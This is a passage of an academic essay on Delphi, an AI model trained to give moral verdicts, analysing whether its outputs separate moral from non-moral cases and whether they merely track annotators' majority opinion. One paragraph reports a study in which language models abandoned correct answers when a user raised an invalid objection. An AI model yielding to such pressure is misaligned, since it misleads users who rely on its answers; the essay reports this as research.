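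The wording of the judgements follows the distinction between moral and non-moral cases loosely. In about a sixth of the free-form examples, the annotators didn't choose the wording. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the revised preprint on Delphi, that they derived the phrases for three of the smaller datasets from the class labels or drew them from handmade lists. Apart from marking some online posts as offensive or lewd, these phrases give the model little information beyond the class label.

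The remaining phrases come from the crowdworkers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules. Their instructions asked them to judge acceptability and suggested words such as "good", "bad", "unacceptable" and "okay". *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reuses 400 of the rules, lists "It's rude to mislead people about your health" and "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace". The first describes a deception as "rude", a word for bad manners. The second uses "bad" for an office romance, though another rule in the dataset uses the same word for betraying a friend.

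Researchers who reuse the dataset have also treated the words as interchangeable. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for language models, groups "it's wrong", "it's rude" and "you shouldn't" under "it's bad".

Delphi's published answers have the same looseness. Most of those below come from the revised preprint's main display of examples:

| Phrase | Situations that received it |
|---|---|
| It's dangerous | Mixing bleach with ammonia; throwing a metal ball |
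| It's irresponsible | Driving a friend to the airport drunk; driving there without bringing your licence; skipping work to visit a museum |
| It's rude | Speaking loudly in a library; speaking loudly there because you lied to others that it was on fire; throwing a meat ball |
| It's wrong | Killing a bear; skipping work; ignoring your boss's call during working hours |
| It's bad | Driving a friend in a stolen car; mowing with a broken mower; drinking soy milk with a soy allergy |

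Some of these words do carry information. "Dangerous" fits both of its cases, and Delphi also returned "disgusting" for cleaning a toilet bowl with a wedding dress. A model with only two answers, good and bad, couldn't have produced these words, and they don't vary at random, so the blind model in the worked example is too simple a picture of Delphi.

But the words don't separate moral cases from non-moral ones. "Irresponsible" covers both risking a friend's life and leaving a document at home. Lying about a fire, which can cause a panic, gets the same word as talking too loudly. Delphi calls stealing a mower "rude" and stealing a car "bad", but it calls missing a call from the boss "wrong". Even "dangerous" leaves open who could be harmed. Mixing bleach with ammonia is imprudent if you live alone, but it is a moral matter if your children are in the kitchen.

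The builders picked these examples to show how Delphi handles changes in context, so they don't show how often its wording fails to match the kind of case. They do show that a user couldn't reliably tell moral cases from non-moral ones by Delphi's wording. The builders' review of Delphi's answers didn't look for this kind of error. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, three of the first preprint's authors marked the outputs they considered approximately correct, including "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant. That answer is reasonable advice, but the mark didn't depend on whether the advice was moral or medical.

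### Two kinds of "okay"

The neutral class hides the distinction more thoroughly because its phrases are blander. Delphi returns "it's okay" both for killing a bear to save a child and for throwing a ball. Killing the bear raises a serious moral question, and concluding that it is permissible requires weighing the bear's life against the child's, whereas throwing a ball raises no moral question.

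"OK" has the same two meanings in Social Chemistry. One of its rules, "It is OK to want to take revenge", is a position on a disputed moral question. Another entry, which appears in *TrustGPT*'s sample, lists "Not caring for Christmas" as okay, though in many households nobody would think this needed permission.

The builders call the neutral class "discretionary", which fits both meanings because a person may choose whether to throw a ball and, on most views, whether to want revenge.

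The positive and negative classes merge moral and non-moral cases as well. All six of the following are answers that Delphi's builders or critics have published:

| Delphi's answer | A moral matter | Not a moral matter |
|---|---|---|
| It's good | Helping a friend | Hitting the hay |
| It's okay | Killing a bear to save a child | Throwing a ball |
| It's bad | Driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car | Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy |

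Each row has one verdict and one phrase, and every verdict is reasonable. The difference between the two columns appears nowhere in Delphi's output.

### A model can learn what its training doesn't require

The argument so far supports step 4, that a network could fit these data about equally well with or without a representation of the moral domain. It doesn't yet support step 5, that Delphi has no such representation.

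One reason for doubt is that Delphi was built on T5-11B, which had already trained on a large body of web text. People on the web often remark that something is rude but not immoral, or that a choice is stupid but hurts nobody else, and a network that learns to fill in missing stretches of such text may well pick up the difference. Fine-tuning on the Norm Bank gave the network no way to express this difference, but it also put no pressure on the network to lose it, since the tie between the two models shows that the loss neither favours nor penalises the sorter.

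The other reason is that knowing the kind of norm can help to predict verdicts. Suppose the data included Turiel's stock examples, wearing pyjamas to school and hitting a classmate, on a day when the head had permitted both. A model that represents dress codes as depending on authority, and hitting as wrong regardless of it, would predict "okay" for the pyjamas and "bad" for the hitting. A model that treats all bad acts alike would predict that the permission excuses both or neither, and would get one verdict wrong. Training on such data would favour something close to sorting moral norms from other norms, even if no annotator had used the word "moral".

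The Norm Bank probably does not contain many such contrasts. Its builders added context by joining each action to the situation that had prompted it, but the answer stays the same in their published examples. "Change plans if there's a good reason" is "okay" both alone and with a situation about someone who gets angry at sudden changes. "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" is "fine" in all six of its forms, including those that mention his failed test and his wish to let out his frustration. These variants give the model practice at reading longer inputs, but not at changing its verdict.

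The useful contrasts have to come from separate rules about similar acts, and there is some evidence that Delphi learned from them. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the 7% or so of the data that contained no qualifying words such as "if", "when" or "without", and another on a random 1% that included examples both with and without such words. The second model was right more often (89.7% against 87.1%), although it had seen about a seventh as many examples.

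The builders also wrote 259 situations by starting from a simple act and adding or changing the context. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. GPT-3 was right on 75.4% with three worked examples in its input and 72.6% with thirty. The builders' headline gap of 16.1 points uses GPT-3's lower score. According to the 2025 article, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's when the context changed, and it also matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

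This is good evidence that Delphi tracks what matters to a verdict. The model may represent manners as lapsing in some circumstances and harm as persisting, or it may have learned a great many separate facts about libraries, lawns and phone calls. The builders' main display of examples doesn't show which, because it never compares manners and harm under the same change of circumstances. Pyjamas become "expected" at a pyjama party, but no example covers hitting someone at a party where the host allows it.

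Researchers could check this with a probe, the standard method, which is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the network's internal activity. If a probe could recover whether a case is moral from Delphi's internal state, step 5 would be false, whatever the phrases look like. Comparing the result with that of the same probe on T5-11B would show whether fine-tuning on the Norm Bank had strengthened the distinction, weakened it or left it unchanged.

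### The builders' defence

Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral and conventional norms in Delphi's training data because they doubt that there is a coherent line between the two. They support this "inclusive approach" with three works: a handbook chapter by Stephen Stich, the study by Kelly and colleagues of when people permit harm, and the study by Fessler and colleagues of seven societies. Stich is an author of all three, so the citations represent one side of an ongoing dispute.

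Even if that side is right, the defence covers only some of the cases. The three works are about the line between morality and convention, so they give the builders a reason not to separate pyjamas at a funeral from an insult to the bereaved. They don't justify grouping either with soy milk, because the people in these studies judged whippings, thefts and beatings, not allergies. Someone can doubt that morality and etiquette differ in kind and still be sure that an allergic reaction isn't a moral failing.

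A reason to include every kind of judgement doesn't justify leaving the kinds unlabelled. If the distinction between moral and non-moral judgements is incoherent, annotators who tried to label them would disagree with each other, and the builders could have reported how much.

A better defence is that Delphi's job was to predict verdicts. The builders describe it as a model of what people in the sample would say, and a model can do that well without separating moral cases from non-moral ones. But the builders sometimes claim more. The revised preprint says that teaching machines values, norms and morality would give them "the ability to recognize moral violations for what they are". A model that returns "it's bad" for both a stolen car and soy milk has predicted that people disapprove of both, but this doesn't show that it recognises the theft as a moral violation.

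### The label that Delphi's builders left out

Forbes and colleagues foresaw the problem when they made Social Chemistry. They asked crowdworkers to record twelve attributes for each rule of thumb (RoT), including a "RoT Category" that distinguishes morality, social norms and other kinds of advice. Its purpose is to separate moral directives from tips and general knowledge, such as the rule about eating when you are hungry. The dataset that supplies most of the Norm Bank therefore has a label for sorting moral cases from non-moral ones.

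Delphi's builders didn't train on Social Chemistry's category label, which isn't among the fields they list as taken from that dataset. The two projects shared four authors (Forbes, Jena Hwang, Maarten Sap and Yejin Choi), so the team must have known the label existed.

Forbes and colleagues also plotted the rules in this dataset by moral judgement and by cultural pressure. They found some actions that people judged morally good or bad but felt no pressure about, and others that people judged morally neutral but felt strong pressure to perform or avoid. The second group sounds a lot like convention. The researchers warn that the plots are illustrations and don't support quantitative claims, because the plotting treats ranked answers as numbers.

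Their own model, the Neural Norm Transformer, was trained on the attributes as well as the rules. One of its tasks was to predict a rule's attributes, including its category, from the rule and a situation. So some of the researchers behind Delphi had trained a model to do a kind of sorting a year before Delphi appeared. Human raters checked how well its output matched the various attributes, and the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

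### Would a new class repair the fault?

Giving Delphi a fourth class, "not a moral matter", alongside positive, neutral and negative would help with throwing a ball but create a new problem for drinking soy milk with an allergy. People think this is a bad idea but not a moral matter, and a model with four classes could record only one of these judgements. It would either keep putting the allergy case in the same class as the stolen car or lose the information that the drink is bad for you.

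The verdict on a case and whether the case is a moral one are separate questions, so they need separate labels. The category attribute could have supplied the second label for about 96% of the free-form examples and all of the yes/no ones. It already covers Social Chemistry, and the Moral Stories examples could have taken the category of the norm they illustrate, since those norms come from Social Chemistry.

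If Delphi had been trained on both labels, it would have had to predict the category, which would have broken the tie in the worked example. But it would still have learned the crowdworkers' idea of where morality ends, which is probably narrower than that of a broader sample. The three categories are also coarse. For example, a Mormon's duty not to drink coffee fits none of them well, unless we count a divine command as a social norm.

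Delphi's builders came close to making a system that separates moral cases from non-moral ones, but in a different way. The 2025 article describes DelphiHYBRID, a version that combines Delphi's predictions with rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". A second network, COMET, generates likely causes and effects of the event. The system then counts the words in them that relate to each principle. The builders call this list of counts a moral saliency vector.

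An event with high counts has morally relevant features, and an event whose counts are all near zero probably doesn't, so the counts could separate a moral case, such as killing a bear to save a child, from a non-moral one, such as throwing a ball. Jiang and colleagues used the counts only to improve verdicts. DelphiHYBRID gained 3.7 points on difficult, morally charged questions from the public demo and lost 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. If used for this sorting, it would probably still fail on the soy milk example, because the word "pain" counts the same whether the pain is the actor's own or someone else's.

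### How to test Delphi on sorting

The tests by Delphi's builders compare verdicts. The revised preprint also lists five follow-up studies: two use Delphi to steer characters in text-based games and to make chatbots safer, two concern moral dilemmas and ethical quandaries, and one examines which moral principles Delphi has learned. As the preprint describes them, none required Delphi to tell moral cases from non-moral ones.

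Delphi's yes/no mode, which predicts whether people would agree with a claim, could be used to test this without retraining. A researcher could enter "it is immoral to drink soy milk if you are allergic to it" and "it is unwise to drink soy milk if you are allergic to it". Most people would reject the first claim and accept the second. If the same two claims were made about stealing a car, most people would accept the first. With a few hundred such pairs, the researcher could estimate how often Delphi correctly tells moral matters from non-moral ones when people clearly agree that the act is bad.

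Delphi would probably do badly at this, given how its training data were made. The builders made the false claims for this mode by reversing the judgement in true ones, for example from "kind" to "rude". Every claim that Delphi learned to reject therefore had the wrong verdict, and none had the right verdict but the wrong kind of judgement. Delphi could reach its 98% accuracy in this mode by checking only whether the judgement in the claim is favourable or unfavourable. A model that did this would agree that drinking the soy milk is immoral, because "immoral" and "unwise" are both unfavourable.

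## Do the model's answers track majority opinion rather than moral concepts?

Even if Delphi had labelled stealing a car immoral and drinking the soy milk only unwise, it could have done so by learning which word most people use for each case. Someone who has the concept of moral wrongness applies it because of something about the act, such as what the theft does to the car's owner, and can keep applying it when most people around them disagree. To assess Talat and colleagues' claim that Delphi can only mimic its annotators, we need to know where majority opinion enters the process.

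### Where the votes are

Critics tend to look for the influence of majority opinion in the training labels. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* says that Delphi's narrow outlook is "presumably" caused by averaging several people's annotations into one correct label. Jiang and colleagues describe no such averaging for the training data. They took the labels from the source datasets. In Social Chemistry, by far the largest of these, the judgement is part of a rule that a crowdworker wrote, so if two workers disagreed about an action, both of their rules could go into the Norm Bank.

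The votes that Jiang and colleagues do describe come later, when they test the model:

| Stage | Who supplies the label | Is there a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the Norm Bank | The source datasets' annotators | None described |
| Automatic scoring | The same annotators, on examples kept out of training | None described |
| Rating whether Delphi's phrases are plausible | Three crowdworkers per answer | Yes, the majority decides |
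| Scoring DelphiHYBRID on hard questions | Five annotators per event | Yes, the majority decides |

The smaller ETHICS dataset excluded disputed scenarios instead of settling them by vote. Workers relabelled each other's scenarios, and any with low agreement were dropped before the model saw them.

### How a split becomes a verdict

Even if nobody takes a vote, the training procedure and the choice of answer together have much the same effect as one. Suppose ten annotators judge "mowing the lawn at eight on a Sunday morning". Six call it rude and four call it okay. If the model gives "rude" a probability of $p$ and "okay" the rest, its loss on these ten labels is

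$$L(p) = -6\ln p - 4\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where $6/p = 4/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.6$. The model does worse if it is more certain than the annotators were:

| Probability of "rude" | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.93 |
| 60% | 6.73 |
| 90% | 9.84 |
| 99% | 18.48 |

So a well-trained model reproduces the split, as a poll of the same people would. But a user who asks Delphi about the lawn gets only one answer. If a model always returns its most likely answer, it will return "it's rude" every time, and the user won't see that four people thought it was okay.

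If the builders had first taken a vote and recorded "rude" for all ten, the loss would have been $-10\ln p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. The user would see the same answer, but the model's probabilities would not reflect the disagreement. With unmerged labels, a researcher can still find the disagreement by reading the probabilities.

The model's most likely answer can differ from majority opinion. If four annotators say "okay", three say "rude" and three say "bad", the most likely phrase is "okay", even though six of the ten disapprove. Delphi's class label reduces this problem because it counts both "rude" and "bad" as negative.

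The Norm Bank seldom has ten people judging the same sentence, but it has many rules about similar acts, and the same arithmetic roughly applies to a group of cases that the network treats alike. The model's probabilities for a new case then reflect how people divided over similar cases.

Using few annotators also distorts the tests. If a population splits 60–40 and a researcher asks five people at random, most of the five will hold the minority view about 32% of the time. Jiang and colleagues partly avoid this on their hard questions by reporting results separately for events on which all five annotators agreed.

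### The counterfactual test

Most people rightly condemn theft, so a model that tracks majority opinion and a model that tracks moral wrongness will both condemn it. The two will agree on most everyday cases, so we can't tell from Delphi's accuracy of around 93% which kind of model it is. To distinguish them, we need to ask whether the model would have approved of something wrong if the annotators had approved of it.

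For cases in the training data, the formula above implies that the model's answers track majority opinion. If six of the ten annotators had said "okay", the best value of $p$ would have been 0.4 and the model would have said "okay". The formula depends only on the labels, not on the lawn or the neighbours' sleep.

Semler (2025) makes the same point about chatbots in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Developers train chatbots further through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which responses people will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If the prompt asks whether women can be doctors, raters rank sexist responses low, and the chatbot learns to avoid them. Semler argues that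 ChatGPT would produce sexist text if the raters had ranked such responses highly. Its match with morality is therefore "only contingent", because it depends on the raters happening to prefer what is right.

Semler convincingly explains what the chatbot's output depends on, but gives a weaker argument that the chatbot lacks moral concepts. He compares ChatGPT to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The man has a bad reason for keeping quiet, but he may know that the joke is sexist and that sexism is wrong. Similarly, a model could represent an answer as sexist and still produce it because training rewarded it. The comparison works for Semler's topic, moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons. To show that a model lacks moral concepts, we would also need evidence about what it represents.

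Jiang and colleagues came close to running the counterfactual test when they tried to adapt Delphi to other moral standards. They trained it on 100 examples for each task in the ETHICS benchmark, some of which ask for the verdict of a particular theory, such as utilitarianism or deontology (the view that rules make acts right or wrong). Delphi did better than T5-11B and UNICORN trained on the same examples, by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. Training on the Norm Bank had evidently taught it something that carries over to other standards. But 100 labels were also enough to move Delphi towards whichever standard they expressed.

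Journalists reported that an early version of the demo answered "It's murder" to "aborting a baby". By version 1.0.4 the answer was "It's acceptable". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* compares the new answer with a 2021 Pew Research poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. Legality and acceptability are different questions, but the poll's split is close to the one in the lawn example, and here too the user sees only one side of it.

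### Why an average can be wrong

Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral judgements at all. They contrast it with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check the ox's weight on a scale, but moral questions have no single answer that we can check, so they consider it a category error to treat the average judgement as the correct one. Their main example is prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe and the majority view in some areas. A model trained on judgements from those areas could inherit that prejudice.

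The Roma example is stronger than the ox example. Averaging worked for the ox because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. A prejudice that most people share pushes their judgements in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't help. This would be a problem even if moral questions had answers as definite as an animal's weight. Talat and colleagues call the discrimination unethical whatever the majority thinks, so they have to accept that there is something the majority has got wrong.

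Talat and colleagues also argue that opinions change, citing slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth, and that they change through public disagreement. People who disagree with a model that returns the prevailing view have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy".

Delphi's builders could reply that, like an opinion poll, it only describes what people think and doesn't settle moral questions. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that outputs moral judgements is prescribing something, whatever its makers intend. A reader who disagrees with the annotators can still accept the report "Most of our annotators would call this wrong". But Delphi's output is "It's wrong", which leaves out whose opinion it is. Its builders could have fixed this by changing the template and showing the probabilities, so the objection applies more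 to how Delphi presents its predictions than to predicting judgements.

### Whose opinions Delphi reproduces

Talat and colleagues predict that Delphi's answers will resemble those of its annotators. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, by Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır of the National Research Council Canada, examines this by putting three psychological questionnaires to Delphi's public demo. Since Delphi returns only good, bad or neutral, the researchers turned each item into several prompts. They wrote ten for an item on religious tradition, including "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition". Delphi got a point for each answer that someone who cares about religion would give and half a point for each neutral one, and it scored 3.5 out of 10.

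| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's results |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | How much weight a person gives to individual rights, the group, and religion or purity | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | How much a person cares about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
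| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Whether everyone's welfare counts equally, and whether harming some people for the greater good can be right | Agreed with every scenario on equal welfare and none on harm for the greater good |

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. The annotators seem to fit this description. In Social Chemistry, 89% were white, 66% were under 40 and 80% had at least some college education. Nobody recorded their politics, but other research finds that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the datasets' makers recruited annotators, lean towards the Democrats.

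The evidence is indirect, because Fraser and colleagues couldn't give the questionnaires to the annotators and instead compared Delphi with published findings about demographic groups. In early trials of the second half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected almost every direct negation, which left no difference between the five foundations. To find a difference, the researchers tested whether Delphi also rejected milder opposing statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". Scores on this half are therefore hard to interpret, because they depend partly on how Delphi handles words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

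Jiang and colleagues give examples that point the same way. Delphi labels greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, so its answers reflect some facts about other countries. But it also labels eating with the left hand as "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. If Delphi's answers tracked the opinion of people there, it would have got this right, but it gave the answer an American would give about eating at home.

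### Where Delphi departs from the majority

Fraser and colleagues also tested Delphi on short stories from psychology experiments, and some of its answers don't fit the majority hypothesis. For example, Haidt's five stories describe harmless but offensive acts, such as a family eating its dead dog. Educated Americans tend not to condemn these acts, so Fraser and colleagues expected Delphi not to either, but it condemned all five.

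Fraser and colleagues then gave Delphi sixteen stories in which somebody breaks a social convention, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. Psychologists had previously shown these stories to 330 people aged 18 to 40, who gave them an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged eleven of the sixteen wrong, including the ketchup story, and put none in its neutral class. Fraser and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi can't tell moral questions from matters of personal taste.

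The comparison is a little unfair because the 330 people rated how wrong the acts were, while Delphi's negative class also covers "rude" and "gross", and many people would call that salad gross. But Delphi also had a neutral class for acts that are up to the individual, and it never used that class, even though most people would put a man's choice of salad dressing there. Its answers on these stories matched neither majority opinion nor any plausible account of morality.

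One possible explanation is that the Norm Bank consists of descriptions of acts that somebody thought worth a comment. An odd detail in one of these descriptions usually means that something is wrong, so a model could learn to treat oddness itself as a sign that an act is wrong. If so, Delphi's answers follow majority opinion on the kinds of cases its annotators discussed and depend on surface cues elsewhere.

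Delphi's results on sacrificial dilemmas are mixed. It had classified every scenario in which somebody does harm for the greater good as unacceptable, so the researchers expected the same result for diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers onto a track with one. Instead, it output "It's ok" for that case and "It's not ok" for pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. People also find pushing the man less acceptable than pulling the switch. Delphi classified the sacrifice as unacceptable in all eight further stories where one person dies to save the rest. These answers look more like verdicts on familiar cases than applications of a principle about harm.

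### Can voting explain the contradictions?

Delphi's answers also contradict each other. It rejected both the statement that an action "can never be wrong" if it follows society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong. It scored religious tradition 3.5 out of 10 as a reason for calling an act right, but agreement with scripture 10 out of 10. Fraser and colleagues had expected some inconsistency from averaging over different annotators.

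Averaging can produce contradictions even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people consider three claims about white lies:

| | Lying is always wrong | A white lie is a lie | Telling a white lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. If a model matched the majority on each claim, its answers would be that lying is always wrong, that white lies are lies, and that white lies are fine. Someone who applied a concept of wrongness consistently couldn't accept all three.

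Majority opinion can't explain the answers about tradition, though. The two statements are direct opposites, so each consistent person rejects exactly one of them, and unless there is a tie, the majority also rejects exactly one. Delphi rejected both, which suggests that it was responding to the wording. This error counts equally against the claims that Delphi has a firm grasp of moral concepts and that it faithfully tracks majority opinion.

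Semler reports similar results for general-purpose language models. Almeida and colleagues gave such models tasks from moral psychology, including legal reasoning. The models' answers often correlated highly with people's, and mostly the same factors explained both, but closer analysis found systematic differences. In an experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun, models that had answered difficult questions correctly often switched to a wrong answer when the user raised an invalid objection. That experiment wasn't about morality, but if the same happens with moral questions, a chatbot's final answer may depend as much on one user's opinion as on the majority's. Both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

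### The human-rights test

Majority opinion conflicts with morality where the majority is prejudiced, so a model that only tracked opinion should fail there. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for such failures against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that didn't come from their annotators. They wrote 38 templates based on it, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and filled each with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements. They counted an error whenever Delphi's answer denied somebody a right.

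Delphi was wrong on 1.3% of them, or about 105. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or social class, such as poor or homeless people, 2.96% for groups defined by continent or region of origin, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Delphi also made errors about some privileged groups, including wealthy people and beautiful people, though at lower rates than for marginalised groups.

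Jiang and colleagues then added "should", so that "poor people have the right to own property" became "poor people should have the right to own property". The error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. They take this to suggest that the model has learned people's aspirations as well as the way things are.

The fall makes sense because the original statements are ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about what everyone is owed or about what North Koreans can do in practice. Someone who believes in human rights could disagree with it on the second reading. The word "should" removes most of this ambiguity. So some of the 1.3% may be accurate answers to the second reading, which the researchers didn't intend, and 0.2% is probably the better estimate of how often Delphi denies people their rights.

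Another explanation is that Delphi tends to agree with any statement of the form "these people should have this right". Some of the 38 statements guard against this because the correct answer is to disagree, as with the one saying that a group is held in slavery. Statements about rights that nobody has would have been a better check, since Delphi's low error rate would mean little if it also agreed that burglars should have the right to their neighbours' house keys.

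The test finds fewer prejudiced answers than the critics' argument might suggest. That may be because few annotators openly rejected these rights, and because the Norm Bank includes Social Bias Frames, which its builders added partly to counter prejudice. A model that tracked the opinions of people who support human rights would do as well on the test as one that understood those rights. The test can detect prejudice that Delphi has absorbed, but a good score doesn't answer the counterfactual question.

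### Rawls and the hybrid models

Jiang and colleagues defend learning from many people's judgements by citing the "decision procedure for ethics" that John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many people with a variety of moral cases and look for patterns in their judgements that reveal their underlying values. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way of doing it at scale. They add that the method keeps the researchers' own moral commitments to a minimum, because they don't have to choose which principles to write down.

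This gives the Delphi team a respectable reason to collect ordinary people's judgements, but it gives less support to Delphi itself. By their account, Rawls wanted to find the common patterns in such judgements. Delphi gives a verdict on each new case without stating any patterns, and any it has learned are encoded in its 11 billion parameters. Fraser and colleagues had to use questionnaires to find out what those patterns might be.

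Rawls later changed the method as well. By 1971 he held that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", sometimes revising principles of justice to fit people's judgements about cases and sometimes revising widely held judgements to fit the principles. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi only does the half that starts from judgements. A model would need the other half to pass the counterfactual test, because that half allows a principle to overrule something most people believe.

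The builders tried two ways of adding it. For Delphi+, they chose 78,131 questions that users had typed into the demo, many of them about gender, race or other identities. They showed each question and Delphi's answer to at least three annotators, who corrected the answers they thought were wrong. After the model was also trained on the corrected answers, its error rate on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the test items were worded with "should".

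The researchers' concern for justice guided which questions they chose, but crowdworkers supplied the verdicts, so Delphi+'s answers still depend on what the crowd says. Delphi+ improves on Delphi because it was trained on crowd judgements about more of the cases that matter. If the crowdworkers had shared a prejudice, Delphi+ would have learned it more thoroughly.

DelphiHYBRID makes a more fundamental change, because some of its verdicts come from rules. It collects Delphi's verdicts on an event, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, together with verdicts from rules based on Bernard Gert's ten principles. It then looks for pairs of verdicts that clash and decides which verdicts to keep by maximising

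$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if it drops at least one of two clashing verdicts. The weight $w_i$ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the event and its paraphrases, and 1 for the rules and for Delphi's verdicts on the parts. The system therefore scores higher when it keeps heavily weighted verdicts and avoids clashes. The final answer is a majority vote among the verdicts it keeps.

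These weights determine how many rule-based verdicts it takes to override the annotators. Suppose the annotators approved of something cruel, so Delphi labels it acceptable, while four rule-based verdicts label it wrong, each clashing with Delphi's. Keeping Delphi's verdict and dropping the rules scores 3 for the verdict and 4 for the avoided clashes, a total of 7. Keeping the rules and dropping Delphi's verdict scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the rules win. With only three such verdicts, the two options tie at 6. If Delphi also labelled one paraphrase acceptable, it would take seven rule-based verdicts to override both of Delphi's. DelphiHYBRID can therefore override its annotators' judgements, which Delphi can't, but the weights make this fairly difficult.

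The rules aren't entirely independent of common opinion either. Gert meant his principles to capture "the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use". That is a better standard than what most people say, since it allows that people can be thoughtless, but it is still a theory of what people accept. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's theory to show that the method works and that they don't endorse it.

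The researchers scored DelphiHYBRID's answers to the hard questions against the majority verdicts of five annotators, so it would have lost a point if it had ever rightly disagreed with a prejudiced majority. The same is true of any test with majority labels, so a rising score on one can't show that a model has moved beyond majority opinion.

### People learn from the majority too

Children also learn moral words from the people around them. A child hears "that's cruel" when somebody pulls the cat's tail and "that's not fair" when somebody takes two turns, and learns to use the words in new cases. If the adults had applied the words differently, the child would have too. So if a model can't have moral concepts because its answers depend on the judgements it learned from, most people don't have them either.

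Talat and colleagues unintentionally support this reply. They cite John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief which seems absurd to a later age may once have been so universal that escaping it took extraordinary genius and courage. The ordinary people Mill was describing went along with wrongs that everybody around them accepted, and many of them would have failed the counterfactual test on slavery. But they could condemn a neighbour for theft and understand an abolitionist who said that slavery was wrong, so it would be strange to conclude that they had no concept of wrongness.

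Semler accepts that children may learn morality partly through praise and scolding, much as a model learns from rewards. For Semler, the difference is that children later become able to reflect on moral principles and reason about them, whereas systems trained on patterns and human ratings don't seem to. This is a better place to draw the line. An abolitionist brought up to accept slavery could start from beliefs that slaveholders shared, such as that it is wrong to separate a mother from her child, and conclude that slavery was wrong. Whether language models can reason this way is an empirical question, and several generations of models have appeared since Semler's examples.

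The counterfactual test is more useful if the researcher changes only some of the judgements. For example, a researcher could relabel every case in the Norm Bank about stealing from tourists as "it's okay" and leave the rest alone, including the general rules against stealing and lying. After retraining Delphi, the researcher could ask about wrongs against tourists that the new labels don't mention, such as selling them fake train tickets or giving them the wrong change. If the approval spread to these cases, the model would be reproducing a prejudice that conflicts with its annotators' other judgements. If it didn't, the model's verdicts on new cases would depend on more than the opinion about tourists in the new labels. Researchers can get both the training code and the Norm Bank, so this experiment is feasible.

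## Can today's language models sort moral from non-moral cases when asked?

Delphi's last round of training covered only verdicts. General-purpose large language models (LLMs) learn mainly by predicting the next word in a wide range of text, including etiquette guides, advice columns, philosophy lectures and arguments about whether somebody was wicked or merely tactless. To do this well, a network has to predict "rude" in some places and "immoral" in others, so the distinction that the Norm Bank left unlabelled affects the training loss at least some of the time. Users can also ask an LLM in ordinary words to sort a case as moral or non-moral.

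### Sorting short phrases

The most direct test so far is in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), which used 14 fairly small models and pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words. In most pairs, one phrase is better by some standard of conduct, as comforting a crying child is better than mocking one. Eighty of the pairs kept involve a moral standard such as harm, honesty or consent, and 107 involve prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of somebody's reasoning. The remaining 40 are descriptive, and differ in how good a thing or situation is rather than in anyone's conduct.

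Five annotators rated each pair without knowing which kind the researchers intended. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five saw the intended kind of standard in it. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. These are clear cases, so it is fair to mark a model wrong for missing them.

The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with five example sentences and ended with a phrase followed by "is a matter of". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the words for the five standards. Each model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability between 81% and 92% of the time.

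Guessing at random among five words would succeed 20% of the time, and always answering "moral" would succeed 43% of the time if the prompts came evenly from the 187 pairs that have a standard. All 14 models did far better than either, including those with about a tenth of Delphi's 11 billion parameters. A network evidently doesn't need to be large to learn this much about the moral domain from ordinary text.

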